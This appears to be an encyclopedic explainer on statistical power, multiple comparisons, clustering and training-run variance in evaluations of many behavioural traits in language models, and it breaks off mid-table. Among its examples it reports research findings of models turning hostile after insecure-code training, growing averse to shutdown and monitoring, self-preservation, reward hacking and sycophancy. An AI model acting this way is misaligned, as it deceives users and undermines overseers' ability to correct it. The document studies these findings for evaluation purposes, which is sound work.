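# Multiple comparisons and statistical power in surveys of many behavioural traits in language models

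## What a survey of many behavioural traits measures

A trait survey is a set of evaluations that scores one or more language models on many behavioural tendencies. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes a text (the prompt) and writes a response. A trait is a tendency that people can describe in words and look for in those responses, such as flattery or risk-seeking. Developers and outside auditors run trait surveys mostly after further training, or fine-tuning, to find out what the training changed besides what it was meant to change.

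When a survey covers dozens or hundreds of traits, some appear to change even though training did not change them, because scores vary from one set of prompts to the next. The same variation hides small real changes. Statisticians call the build-up of false findings the multiple comparisons problem, and they call a test's ability to detect a real change its power.

### From a trait description to a score

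Researchers begin a survey by writing a description of each trait or having a language model generate one. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) describes both ends of each scale. In its description of sycophancy, a model at the high end defers to the user's views regardless of evidence, while a model at the low end keeps to accurate positions and disagrees respectfully.

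The next step is to write prompts that give the trait a chance to appear. Zeng and colleagues used 40 questions per trait and required each question to make sense without any other context. One of their sycophancy questions invites the model to agree that social media has made society shallower, which a sycophantic model will do and a less sycophantic one may not.

Both models answer the same prompts under the same settings. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) insist on this in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, because otherwise a difference between two sets of prompts can be mistaken for a difference between two models. Another language model, the judge, then reads each question with its response and scores how strongly the response shows the trait. Zeng and colleagues had their judge give a whole number from 0 to 100.

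Finally, the researcher averages each model's scores on a trait and subtracts one mean from the other to get the shift. If flattery averages 31 points before training and 37 after, the shift is 6 points, which means this judge rated the responses to these prompts as somewhat more flattering, on average, after training. A different judge or another batch of prompts would give a somewhat different number.

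### Why surveys include traits that nobody meant to train

The case for surveying many traits rests on experiments in which narrow training changed unrelated behaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose answers all contained security holes. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on validation tasks, as expected. It also gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code, including the claim that AI should enslave humans. On one set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The researchers selected those questions, so the 20% does not estimate how often the model would give misaligned answers in ordinary conversation.

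In control experiments, the training conversations contained the same insecure code, but the user had explicitly asked for it (for a class, say), and no similar misalignment appeared. A developer who inspected only the code would have had little reason to expect this difference, and so little basis for choosing in advance which few traits to check.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found a milder side effect of a more ordinary kind of training. They fine-tuned five models to sound warmer and then tested them on factual questions, medical questions, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. On average, the warm models were 7.43 percentage points more likely to answer incorrectly than the originals, and the gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question. Training on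 the same conversations in a cold style did not produce the same consistent loss of accuracy, which suggests that warmth itself was the cause. A developer relying on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics would have missed most of this loss, because the warm models did about as well on them as the originals, apart from the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

A jump from 0% to 20% hardly needs a statistical test. The warmth effect is smaller, but Ibrahim and colleagues had a lot of data for detecting it. They asked two versions of each of five models 1,625 questions, which gave 8,125 answers on each side of the comparison. A survey that spreads its budget over hundreds of traits has far fewer answers for each.

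### How large real surveys are

Surveys often take their statements from the Persona set, which Ethan Perez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published with *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). The set has 135 behavioural categories with 1,000 statements each. The original format calls for very short answers, such as "Yes" or "No". Pope and colleagues reworded the prompts to get free-form responses, because two models can give the same first word and still differ in how they hedge or justify it. They also found that some categories don't show up reliably in open-ended text, and for one experiment they kept only the 36 most concrete ones. A survey may therefore be able to measure fewer behaviours than it has labels.

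Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, had models fill in psychological questionnaires designed for people. The scores come from the models' answers about themselves, without a judge, so they are only indirect evidence of how the models behave when users ask for advice.

| Survey | Traits | Material | Models | Source of the score |
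|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona set, as described by Pope and colleagues | 135 categories | 1,000 statements per category | 2 in each comparison | A language model scores free-form responses from 0 to 100 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 53 | 40 prompts per trait | 2 | A judge scores responses from 0 to 100 |
| Fedorinina and colleagues | 56 | 11 questionnaires, three runs at each temperature (randomness) setting | 22 | The model's own answers, rescaled to 0–100 |

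Twenty-two models form 231 pairs, so each trait adds 231 possible comparisons. With 56 traits, a reader of the psychometric study could look through 12,936 differences for interesting ones. Zeng and colleagues compared each model with a steered version of itself, in which they added a direction to the model's internal activations to push it towards a trait. The statistical problem is much the same as when comparing models before and after training, since in both cases a researcher subtracts one mean score from another for each trait.

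### One trait and its standard error

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model and compares it with the original on 300 traits, using 100 prompts per trait and collecting one response from each model to each prompt. The judge scores the resulting 60,000 responses from 0 to 100. Suppose also that the training has shifted 30 of the traits. The other 270 are null traits, meaning that the two models do not differ on them. The developer does not know which traits are null.

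Each prompt has a paired difference, which is the new model's score minus the old model's score on that prompt. For flattery, these differences might be +20, −5, 0, +40 and so on, with a mean of 6. Their standard deviation, which measures how far individual values typically lie from the mean, is 25 points for every trait in this example.

That figure is realistic, perhaps a little cautious. Zeng and colleagues kept the individual scores for 22 of their traits, and the standard deviation of a single model's scores under fixed conditions averaged about 15 points. If two models' scores vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 15 points, their difference has a standard deviation of √(15² + 15²), or about 21. It is lower if the two models' scores rise and fall together across prompts. But the standard deviations for a single model ranged from 0 to 44 points, so a real survey measures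 some traits far more precisely than others.

The mean of 6 points is an estimate, partly because the 100 flattery prompts are in effect a sample from a much larger set that could have been used. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about the items in any benchmark. The model's responses to the same prompt can also vary. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* notes that evaluation pipelines often treat a language model as if it always gave the same output, although sampling and even hardware introduce randomness.

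The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it would take with unlimited data. For the mean of n independent paired differences with standard deviation s it is

standard error = s / √n = 25 / √100 = 2.5 points.

If unlimited flattery prompts would show a shift of 4 points between two models, about two-thirds of surveys with 100 prompts would measure a shift between 1.5 and 6.5 points. This margin of 2.5 points covers only the variation from sampling prompts and responses for the same two models. It does not cover the variation between training runs, where a different random seed would produce a different model.

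The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that there is no true difference. For flattery, this means that the paired difference would average zero over unlimited prompts and that the observed 6 points arose from chance in sampling.

The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the observed one, if the null hypothesis is true. Six points is 2.4 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.016. Among traits that had not moved, roughly one in sixty would show a shift of 6 points or more in either direction. By convention, many researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, which in this survey means an observed shift of more than 4.9 points. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, which can lead to serious errors in this survey, where 270 traits are null.

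A *confidence interval* is a range around the estimate, built by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated surveys. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so for flattery it runs from 1.1 to 10.9 points. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, objects to the common practice of drawing error bars that extend only one standard error to each side. Such a bar would run from 3.5 to 8.5 points here and make the estimate look more precise, but bars of that length capture the true value only about 68% of the time. He also warns that the 1.96 rule works poorly with fewer than about 30 data points or when scores are far from a normal distribution. Scores can be far from normal when a trait almost never appears, because most of them are zero.

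*Power* is the probability that a test detects a real shift of a given size. If training has raised flattery by 5 points, the developer's test at the 0.05 threshold will detect the increase about 52% of the time. The power is 98% for a shift of 10 points and 17% for a shift of 2.5 points.

### False alarms and missed shifts

The developer can make two kinds of error about a trait. A false alarm, or false discovery, is a null trait that the survey reports as shifted. A missed shift is a real change that the survey fails to report. At the 0.05 threshold, each of the 270 null traits has a 5% risk of a false alarm, regardless of the results for the other traits. For the 30 traits that did change, the risk of a miss depends on the size of the change. It is 48% for a shift of 5 points and 2% for a shift of 10.

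With a fixed amount of data, reducing the risk of a false alarm raises the risk of missing a real shift, and vice versa. Suppose the developer now reports only shifts of more than three standard errors, or 7.5 points. The risk of a false alarm on a null trait falls from 5% to about 0.3%, but the power to detect a real shift of 5 points also falls, from 52% to 16%.

Whether a false positive or a missed shift is worse depends on how the results will be used. Pope and colleagues treat false positives as a substantial concern in this kind of audit, and that seems right for a published list of side effects, since readers will take each entry as a finding. A developer who screens a model before release may reasonably accept more false positives in order to miss fewer shifts, because a false positive can be rechecked with fresh prompts, while a missed shift may reach users.

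Missed shifts are also harder to notice, because a trait whose shift was missed looks the same as one that never moved. *Consciousness Cluster* describes a small survey of this kind. It trained GPT-4.1 on 600 examples to say that it is conscious, then tested 20 preferences that were absent from the training data. The model became more averse to being shut down and to having its reasoning monitored, among other changes. There was no clear change in its attitude to red teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave) or in any wish for a physical body. The training may have left these two preferences alone, or it may have moved them by less than the test could detect. Only the power of the test, or a confidence interval around each result, helps to distinguish these two possibilities.

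### How rarely evaluation papers test for significance

Bean and colleagues give the best available count of how often researchers do this arithmetic. They started with 46,114 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences up to 2024 and selected 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then coded these articles using a fixed list of questions. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

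The 16% figure is somewhat uncertain. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement across all questions was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give). Most of the benchmarks measure capabilities such as reasoning or coding, and the review excludes work that companies publish without peer review. *EvalSafetyGap*, a 2026 survey of evaluation failures, rightly cautions that the 16% finding does not mean the remaining benchmark differences are noise. Many of them are surely real, but readers have no way of telling which.

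Statistical reporting may be improving. Arawjo reports seeing more error bars in AI developers' charts lately, though the bars mostly show one standard error and are often unlabelled. Among the trait surveys, Pope and colleagues test every difference they report and correct for the number of tests. Zeng and colleagues give no error bars for individual traits in their main results because they had kept prompt-by-prompt scores for only 22 of the 53 traits. They ask readers to treat the changes as descriptive estimates.

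## Noise from prompts, repeated responses and judges

In the running example, the 100 paired differences for flattery have a standard deviation of 25 points. Part of this spread exists because training changed the model's behaviour more on some prompts than on others. The rest is chance, because the model might have responded differently to the same prompt and the judge might have scored the same response differently. Extra prompts reduce both sources of noise, while extra responses to the same prompts reduce only the chance variation.

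### Splitting the variance

If both models answered one prompt an unlimited number of times, the difference between their average scores would be the true difference for that prompt. The shift the researcher wants to know is the mean of these true differences over all possible prompts. The variance of the true differences, ω², describes how much they vary from prompt to prompt.

With one response from each model, the observed paired difference equals the true difference plus an error. The variance of this error, σ², combines the response noise and judge noise of both models. If each model responds k times and the researcher averages the scores, the errors partly cancel and their variance falls to σ²/k. Averaging over n independent prompts divides both parts by n:

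variance of the mean paired difference = ω²/n + σ²/(nk).

The standard error is the square root of this variance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a version in which each model has its own response noise and number of responses.

Let ω² be 225 and σ² be 400 for every trait in the example. The total variance is then 625 and the standard deviation is 25, so one response to each of 100 prompts gives a standard error of 2.5 points, as before.

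| Prompts | Responses per prompt from each model | Total responses from each model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 2 | 400 | 1.46 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 1.25 |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 1.5 |

For the same 400 responses, new prompts reduce the standard error much more than repeats do. With only 100 prompts, the standard error never falls below 1.5, because repetition does not reduce ω²/n. Miller gives a similar example with right-or-wrong questions whose difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial. Collecting two responses per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half, but no number of responses cuts it by more than two thirds.

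Repeats are still useful when good prompts are hard to write. They also let a researcher estimate σ² from the scatter among responses to the same prompt, which is impossible with one response per prompt. The formula s/√n is still correct with single responses, because the spread of the paired differences already includes both sources of noise.

A researcher who has four responses per prompt must average their scores within each prompt before computing the standard error. Treating the 400 paired scores as independent would give a standard error of 1.25 instead of 1.8, and a trait with no true difference would then pass the 0.05 threshold about 17% of the time.

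Miller advises against lowering the temperature (randomness) setting to reduce response noise. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so each question scores exactly 0 or 1. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated responses cannot reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score, so the survey may describe a model that behaves differently from the one people use.

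If the answer is a single word, the researcher can read its probability directly from the model, which eliminates response noise. This would work for the Persona set in its original yes-or-no format, but not for the free-form responses that Pope and colleagues preferred.

### Prompts as a sample or as a fixed list

The term ω²/n belongs in the formula only if the prompts represent a larger set. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, calls that set the "question universe". If the 100 flattery prompts are a random sample from it, the confidence interval of 1.1 to 10.9 points applies to the average shift over the universe, including prompts that nobody has written yet.

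A developer may instead care about one fixed list of prompts, such as the 100 that every new release has to pass. The choice of prompts then adds no uncertainty, so only response and judge noise remain. The standard error is √(400/100), or 2.0 points, and the interval for flattery narrows to between 2.1 and 9.9. With four responses per prompt, the standard error falls to 1.0. But the developer can claim only that the new model is more flattering on these 100 prompts.

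Sampling from a limited pool lies between these two cases. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) applies the standard correction from survey sampling, which multiplies ω²/n by (1 − n/N) when n prompts are drawn at random from a pool of N. Drawing 100 of the 1,000 statements in a Persona category gives a standard error of 2.45, barely below the uncorrected 2.5, while drawing 100 from a pool of 200 gives 2.26.

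Many trait surveys use prompts that a language model wrote from a description of the trait. Researchers can reasonably treat these as a random sample of what that model would write under the same instructions. Extending the result to real users' conversations requires a separate argument that the prompts resemble those conversations, because a standard error doesn't measure that resemblance. If researchers pick out the most revealing prompts, as Betley and colleagues did for their 20% figure, the prompts are no longer a random sample even of what the model would write, and are best treated as a fixed list.

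### Why both models should answer the same prompts

Some prompts draw flattery from almost any model. If both models answer them, this common tendency cancels when the researcher subtracts one score from the other:

variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B.

Suppose each model's flattery scores have a standard deviation of 25 points and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts. The paired differences then also have a standard deviation of 25 points. If the models had answered separate sets of 100 prompts, the standard error would be 3.5 instead of 2.5, and the observed 6-point shift would have a p-value of 0.09 instead of 0.016.

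Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' scores on popular evaluations. When two models' scores are equally variable, pairing reduces the variance by a share equal to the correlation, which here would be 30% to 70%. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third at a correlation of 0.5, but his formula gives one half.) A fine-tuned model probably resembles its original more than it resembles a competitor's model, so pairing may reduce variance more in trait surveys. Pairing does not reduce response noise, because that noise is independent in the two models.

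Surveys of three or more language models can keep this benefit by fitting one statistical model to all the scores, as long as it includes a term for each prompt. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six language models on 1,497 exam questions. His first statistical model included the subject of each question but had no term for the individual question. The standard error of the difference between two language models was 1.57 percentage points, about the same as if they had answered separate sets of questions. Adding a term for each question reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from a direct paired comparison.

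### Prompts that are variants of one scenario

The variance formula assumes independent prompts. A language model asked for 100 prompts that test for flattery may in effect write ten scenarios, such as a user sharing a first novel, with ten variants of each that change the genre or the user's name. If training made the tested model gush about first novels, it will do so in all ten variants, and the researcher will learn little more from them than from one.

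Statisticians call such groups clusters. With m prompts per cluster, the variance grows by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance in paired differences that lies between clusters. If ρ is 0.2, ten scenarios with ten variants each have a design effect of 2.8. The standard error rises from 2.5 to 4.2 points, and the 100 prompts give about as much precision as 36 independent ones. The same calculation applies to repeated responses, with each prompt as a cluster. In that case ρ is 225/625, or 0.36, and four responses per prompt have a design effect of 2.08. Multiplying the standard error of 1.25 by √2.08 again gives 1.8.

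The effect of clustering varies widely in practice. Qiu measured it for school mathematics problems generated from templates and for coding tasks taken from software repositories. For the mathematics problems, ρ was about 0.74. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. For the coding tasks, ρ was about 0.04, and taking 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation by only a quarter.

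Variants of one flattery scenario look more like problems from a template than like tasks from a repository. But Qiu studied the scores of single models. The ρ for paired differences between two models may be lower, because subtracting one score from the other cancels the effect a scenario has on both. A survey therefore has to estimate ρ from its own data.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for this correlation without a separate estimate of ρ. The researcher subtracts the mean shift from every paired difference, sums the results within each scenario and squares each sum. Adding these squares, taking the square root and then dividing by the number of prompts gives the clustered standard error. It is larger when variants of a scenario deviate from the mean in the same direction, because unrelated deviations mostly cancel in the sum.

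Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic's models on three evaluations. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered error was 1.34 and the ordinary one 0.44, a ratio of 3.05. The ratio was 1.88 on a test that asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, and 1.10 on another reading test. Simulations by Mandujano Reyes gave ratios between 1.4 and 2.1. A survey whose standard errors were three times too small would wrongly report shifts in about half of the traits that had not changed.

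Clustered standard errors are unreliable with few clusters, because a handful of scenarios gives a poor estimate of how much scenarios differ. Qiu tried a related method that resamples whole clusters. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten mathematics templates, 53% with two repositories and never with one. He had more success estimating ρ from a separate pilot and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect, which brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the mathematics problems. He recommends that the pilot include at least 15 sources, with several problems from each. Writing more scenarios from the start is better still, since adding problems to each template can improve precision very little. With a ρ of 0.74, going from five to ten problems per template reduced the standard deviation by only about 2%.

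### Intervals for few prompts and rare traits

An interval of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, by which the mean of many independent values roughly follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this approximation on simulated right-or-wrong evaluations with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, so a test based on it would give false positives 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

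The approximation is worst when a rate is near 0% or 100%, as it is for many harmful traits. Suppose a researcher counts responses that threaten the user and finds none in 100. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval that contains only 0%, even though the true rate could be higher. The Wilson interval, another formula for proportions, runs from 0% to 3.7%. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating every rate as equally likely has nearly the same upper end, 3.6%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of these two intervals when evaluating a single model.

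Scores from 0 to 100 have a similar problem. If 97 paired differences are zero and three are +60, the mean is 1.8 points and the usual interval runs from −0.2 to 3.8, which includes a decrease even though no score went down. If 3% of all possible prompts produce this effect, about one in twenty sets of 100 prompts would contain none of them and give a standard error of zero.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared many methods in simulations with 15 to 100 items and built the best performers into a free Python package, evalstats. His recommendations depend on the kind of score:

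| Score | Interval for one model's average | Interval for the mean paired difference | Test of the paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Wilson | Bonett–Price | McNemar mid-p |
| 0 to 100 | Logit-t | Logit-t | Wilcoxon signed-rank |
| A few ordered grades, such as 1 to 5 | Logit-t | Bayesian (NIG) | Wilcoxon signed-rank |

The logit-t interval uses a transformed scale, so it stays within the score range. The Wilcoxon test uses the ranks of the differences, so it can disagree with an interval for the mean when a few large differences produce most of the shift.

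For paired yes-or-no scores, Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method. Arawjo found that the Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case coverage than this method, controlled false alarms better and ran much faster. Arawjo and Bowyer's team both warn against the popular bootstrap method, which builds an interval by resampling the observed scores. Bootstrap intervals are usually too narrow in small samples, and for paired yes-or-no data, none of the versions Arawjo tried reached 95% coverage, even with 100 items.

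In the running example, with 100 prompts and scores spread over much of the scale, the normal approximation is good enough to reason with. A real survey of 300 traits will include many that almost never appear, and these need the better methods. A better interval formula does not correct for clustering, though. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered questions in small samples, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters reached the right coverage.

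### What repeated runs of Bloom show

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) measured some of these sources of noise in *Bloom*, their open-source software for automated evaluation. Bloom has a language model read a description of a behaviour and write scenarios that might bring it out. In each scenario, a model plays the user and any software tools in a conversation (a "rollout") with the model under test. A judge then scores the behaviour in each rollout from 1 to 10, and the elicitation rate is the share of rollouts that score 7 or more.

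The researchers tested 16 models for four behaviours, including self-preservation and a form of sycophancy that feeds users' delusions. For each model and behaviour, they ran three suites of 100 rollouts and drew error bars showing the standard deviation of the three elicitation rates. Most of the bars were short. If the true rate were 50%, chance alone would give a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between suites of 100 independent rollouts, and if it were 10%, 3 points.

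However, a standard deviation estimated from three repeats is very imprecise. If the true value is 5 points, the estimate from three suites will fall between 0.8 and 9.6 in 95% of cases, and below 2.5 in 22% of cases. Among 64 such bars, about 14 would be less than half the correct length by chance. A bar of one standard deviation on each side includes the long-run rate only about 77% of the time, and a 95% interval from three repeats has to extend about 2.5 standard deviations each way. The 300 individual scores contain much more information. At a rate of 50%, they give a standard error of about 2.9 points, provided the scenarios are independent.

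Gupta and colleagues also ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Scores hardly varied for scenarios that almost always or almost never brought out the behaviour. They varied most for scenarios with middling averages, where a small difference early in a conversation could change the result. The same pattern appeared across five reworded versions of each of ten scenarios. This is partly because scores have little room to vary when their average is near the end of a scale. On a scale from 1 to 10, the standard deviation cannot exceed about 2.1 when the average is 1.5, but it can reach 4.5 when the average is 5.5. Response noise therefore differs between traits, and it can grow after training if a trait rises from near the bottom of the scale to the middle.

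Conversations with a simulated user also weaken pairing. The simulated user reacts to what each model writes, so two conversations that start from the same scenario soon diverge. Researchers who need a strict comparison can set Bloom to send fixed single prompts word for word.

To isolate judge noise, Gupta and colleagues had several judges score the same transcripts five times. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5 often did, especially for self-preservation and for reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer. If the judge scores each response j times, only the judge's part of the noise shrinks:

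variance = ω²/n + response noise/(nk) + judge noise/(nkj).

Suppose the judge contributes 100 of the 400 units of σ² in the running example. Scoring every response five times would lower the standard error only from 2.5 to 2.3 points. The gain is larger with a noisier judge, but switching to a more consistent one may cost less than repeated scoring.

A judge can score consistently and still be inaccurate. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared these labels with the scores of 11 judges. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human labels, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. They note that they had refined the judging prompt by looking at these two models' mistakes, which probably helped the two models.

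### Bias that remains with unlimited data

If a judge overrates flattery by 10 points in every response from both models, the error cancels in the paired difference. Some error remains if the judge's scores also depend on something else that training changed, such as the length of the responses.

Arawjo illustrates this with constructed data in which a new instruction improves feedback by 1.5 points on a 25-point scale and also shortens it. The judge favours long texts, so it scores the improved version 0.08 points lower, yet its agreement with human raters looks excellent (0.83, where 1 is perfect). In his wider simulations on five-point scales, most measures of agreement predicted this problem poorly. False alarms from uncorrected judge scores were most frequent when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90.

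He recommends prediction-powered inference, which combines many judge scores with a few human ones. In its simplest form, the researcher takes the shift the judge measured on all prompts, has people score a random subset, and adds the average of the human difference minus the judge difference on that subset. In the constructed example, 15 human labels for each version moved the estimate from −0.08 to 1.43. Arawjo advises at least 30 labels per version. For 300 traits and two models, that would be 18,000 human scores, so a developer will probably have to limit this check to the traits that matter most.

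The model that writes the scenarios is another source of bias. Gupta and colleagues had four models each write 100 scenarios for testing political bias. Almost all of GPT-5's questions were neutral, while Grok 4 wrote the most questions with a Democratic slant. A thousand more scenarios from GPT-5 would give a precise estimate of how models respond to neutral questions, but models may respond differently to loaded ones.

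Results also depend on which model conducts the scenarios. Gupta and colleagues had four models conduct the same scenarios with a model that had been made to grow more cheerful as a conversation goes on. The gap between this model and a normal one was only 1 point when GPT-5 conducted the scenarios, compared with about 6 points for the other three.

More data cannot remove systematic errors such as bias from the choice of scenario writer. If that choice biases a measured shift by 3 points, and the standard error with 100 prompts is 2.5 points, the typical total error is √(3² + 2.5²), or 3.9 points. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error falls to 0.25 points, but the typical total error is still 3.01 points.

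In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) studied how the background material given to an auditor affects its findings. They used Petri, a tool in which an auditor model invents a scenario and plays it out with the model under test. Two auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, each tested Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on coding tasks. The auditors worked with no extra material, with a real codebase for inspiration, or with transcripts of the tested model from a related benchmark. The researchers ran each combination 20 times, and three judges scored the behaviour from 1 to 10.

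For reward hacking (unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks), the material given to the auditor made a large difference to the score. When Grok audited Grok, the average fell from 4.8 to 1.3 once the auditor had the codebase. When GPT-5.6 audited Grok, the average rose from 1.7 to 6.1 once the auditor had the transcripts. The 95% intervals for the GPT-5.6 averages, 1.1 to 2.6 and 5.0 to 7.1, are far apart, so 20 runs were enough to rule out chance. More runs would have narrowed the intervals without removing the difference between the averages.

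In follow-up experiments, giving auditors only the benchmark's abstract raised the scores nearly as much as giving them transcripts, so the auditors seem to have learned mainly what kind of scenario to build. With a differently worded description of reward hacking, the codebase still lowered scores in three of the four auditor–target pairs, but the transcripts no longer raised them. For sycophancy and compliance with harmful instructions, neither the codebase nor the transcripts had a consistent effect.

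The sycophancy scores suggest that such effects don't cancel even when the same auditor tests both models. With GPT-5.6 as auditor and no extra material, DeepSeek averaged 5.7 and Grok 3.4. With the codebase, DeepSeek averaged 4.1 and Grok 5.0. This is the most striking contrast in a large table, so it probably overstates the typical effect, and the difference with the codebase could, on its own, be chance. But Slater and colleagues also tested whether the effect of the material varied between auditor–target pairs, and for sycophancy it did (p = 0.001). The problem could be milder when comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, because the two versions may be more alike than Grok and DeepSeek.

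Slater and colleagues suggest piloting an audit with several auditor models. A trait survey can go further by dividing its prompts among several scenario writers and giving both models the same prompts. Each writer's prompts then form a cluster, so the uncertainty estimate includes disagreement between writers, which would otherwise be a hidden bias. Three or four writers are too few to measure that disagreement well, but they can show whether a shift appears only in one writer's prompts. Neither approach captures variation between training runs.

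## Differences between training runs

Fine-tuning the same model twice, on the same data and with the same settings, produces two slightly different models because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. The software derives these choices from a number called the random seed. Each execution of the procedure with its own seed is a training run. If flattery rises by 6 points in one run, it might rise by 2 or by 9 in another.

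A measured shift of 6 points can therefore support two claims. The first is that this fine-tuned model flatters more than the original. To support it, the developer needs enough prompts, and the standard errors given so far apply. The second is that training on this data, in this way, makes models flatter more. For that, the developer also needs several training runs, because each run provides only one sample of the procedure's effect.

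A company about to release a particular model mainly needs the claim about the model, since its users will never use the other models that the same training could have produced. A researcher who warns that a type of training data causes flattery is making a claim about the procedure. A company that plans to retrain next month and wants to know whether the side effect will come back also needs a claim about the procedure.

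### Sampling seeds and training seeds

The word "seed" is often ambiguous because training and sampling each have one. Changing the training seed gives a new model, while changing the sampling seed gives new responses from the same model. A chart with error bars "over ten seeds" could therefore show variation between models or between responses from one model.

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, used sampling seeds. They first trained models on documents about fictitious characters with two behaviours each. One character, Ducky, explains science like a rubber duck and discourages human friendships. A second round of fine-tuning taught only one of the two behaviours. When models were taught Ducky's rubber-duck style, they also began urging users to give up their friends. Across three characters and two base models, the behaviour left out of the second round appeared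 in 23% to 93% of responses. It never appeared when the researchers skipped either stage of training.

Each of these percentages comes from a trained model answering 10 questions once under each of 10 sampling seeds. The error bars show the standard deviation of the ten resulting rates, so they don't measure how much results would vary if the model were retrained. The paper reports no repeated training runs.

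Having only one training run per combination of character and base model matters little for the main finding, because the untaught behaviour appeared in all six combinations, each trained separately. It matters more for smaller differences. On MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, the original model scored 72.5%. It scored 70.3% after training on documents about a character that loves owls and acacia trees, and 72.0% and 72.1% after training on documents about the other two characters. The standard deviation across sampling seeds was at most 0.5 points, so sampling noise doesn't explain the drop to 70.3%. But with one run per character, the drop could be due to either the owl documents or chance variation between training runs.

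### Adding runs to the variance formula

Suppose a researcher could measure the shift in each run with unlimited prompts and responses. The shifts would still differ from run to run. Let τ² be their variance. With r runs, n prompts and k responses per prompt, the average shift has

variance = τ²/r + ω²/n + σ²/(nkr).

As before, ω² measures how much the true shift varies between prompts, and σ² combines response and judge noise. The formula assumes that all runs use the same prompts, so ω² is not divided by r. It also assumes that the researcher collects new responses from the original model for each run.

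If τ is 3 points for flattery, a single run with 100 prompts estimates the procedure's average result with a standard error of √(9 + 2.25 + 4), or 3.9 points.

| Training runs | Prompts | Standard error for the model | Standard error for the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| 1 | unlimited | 0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 100 | 2.5 for each model | 2.2 |
| 5 | unlimited | 0 for each model | 1.3 |

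With one training run, the standard error for the procedure cannot fall below 3 points, however many prompts the developer writes. The observed 6-point shift has a p-value of 0.016 for the claim about the model and 0.12 for the claim about the procedure.

More prompts can even make a misreading more likely. Suppose the procedure has no average effect on a trait, but its effect varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. A test that ignores this variation will report a shift in 21% of runs if it uses 100 prompts and in 87% if it uses 10,000. Most of the additional reports are correct that the model shifted slightly, but a reader who attributes those shifts to the training data will be wrong.

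A researcher also can't estimate τ from a single run. If a run happens to come out 3 points too flattering, its scores rise by about 3 points across all the prompts. This raises the mean but doesn't change the scatter around it, which the researcher uses to compute the standard error.

### How much runs differ in practice

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) discovered the problem partway through the project they describe in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. They were fine-tuning open models to reason in Greek, and accuracy was not improving. They took this for a fault in their training data and built five more datasets to fix it. Eventually they trained one configuration of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 model with three seeds and changed nothing else.

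| Measure | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 76.2 | 68.7 | 76.4 |
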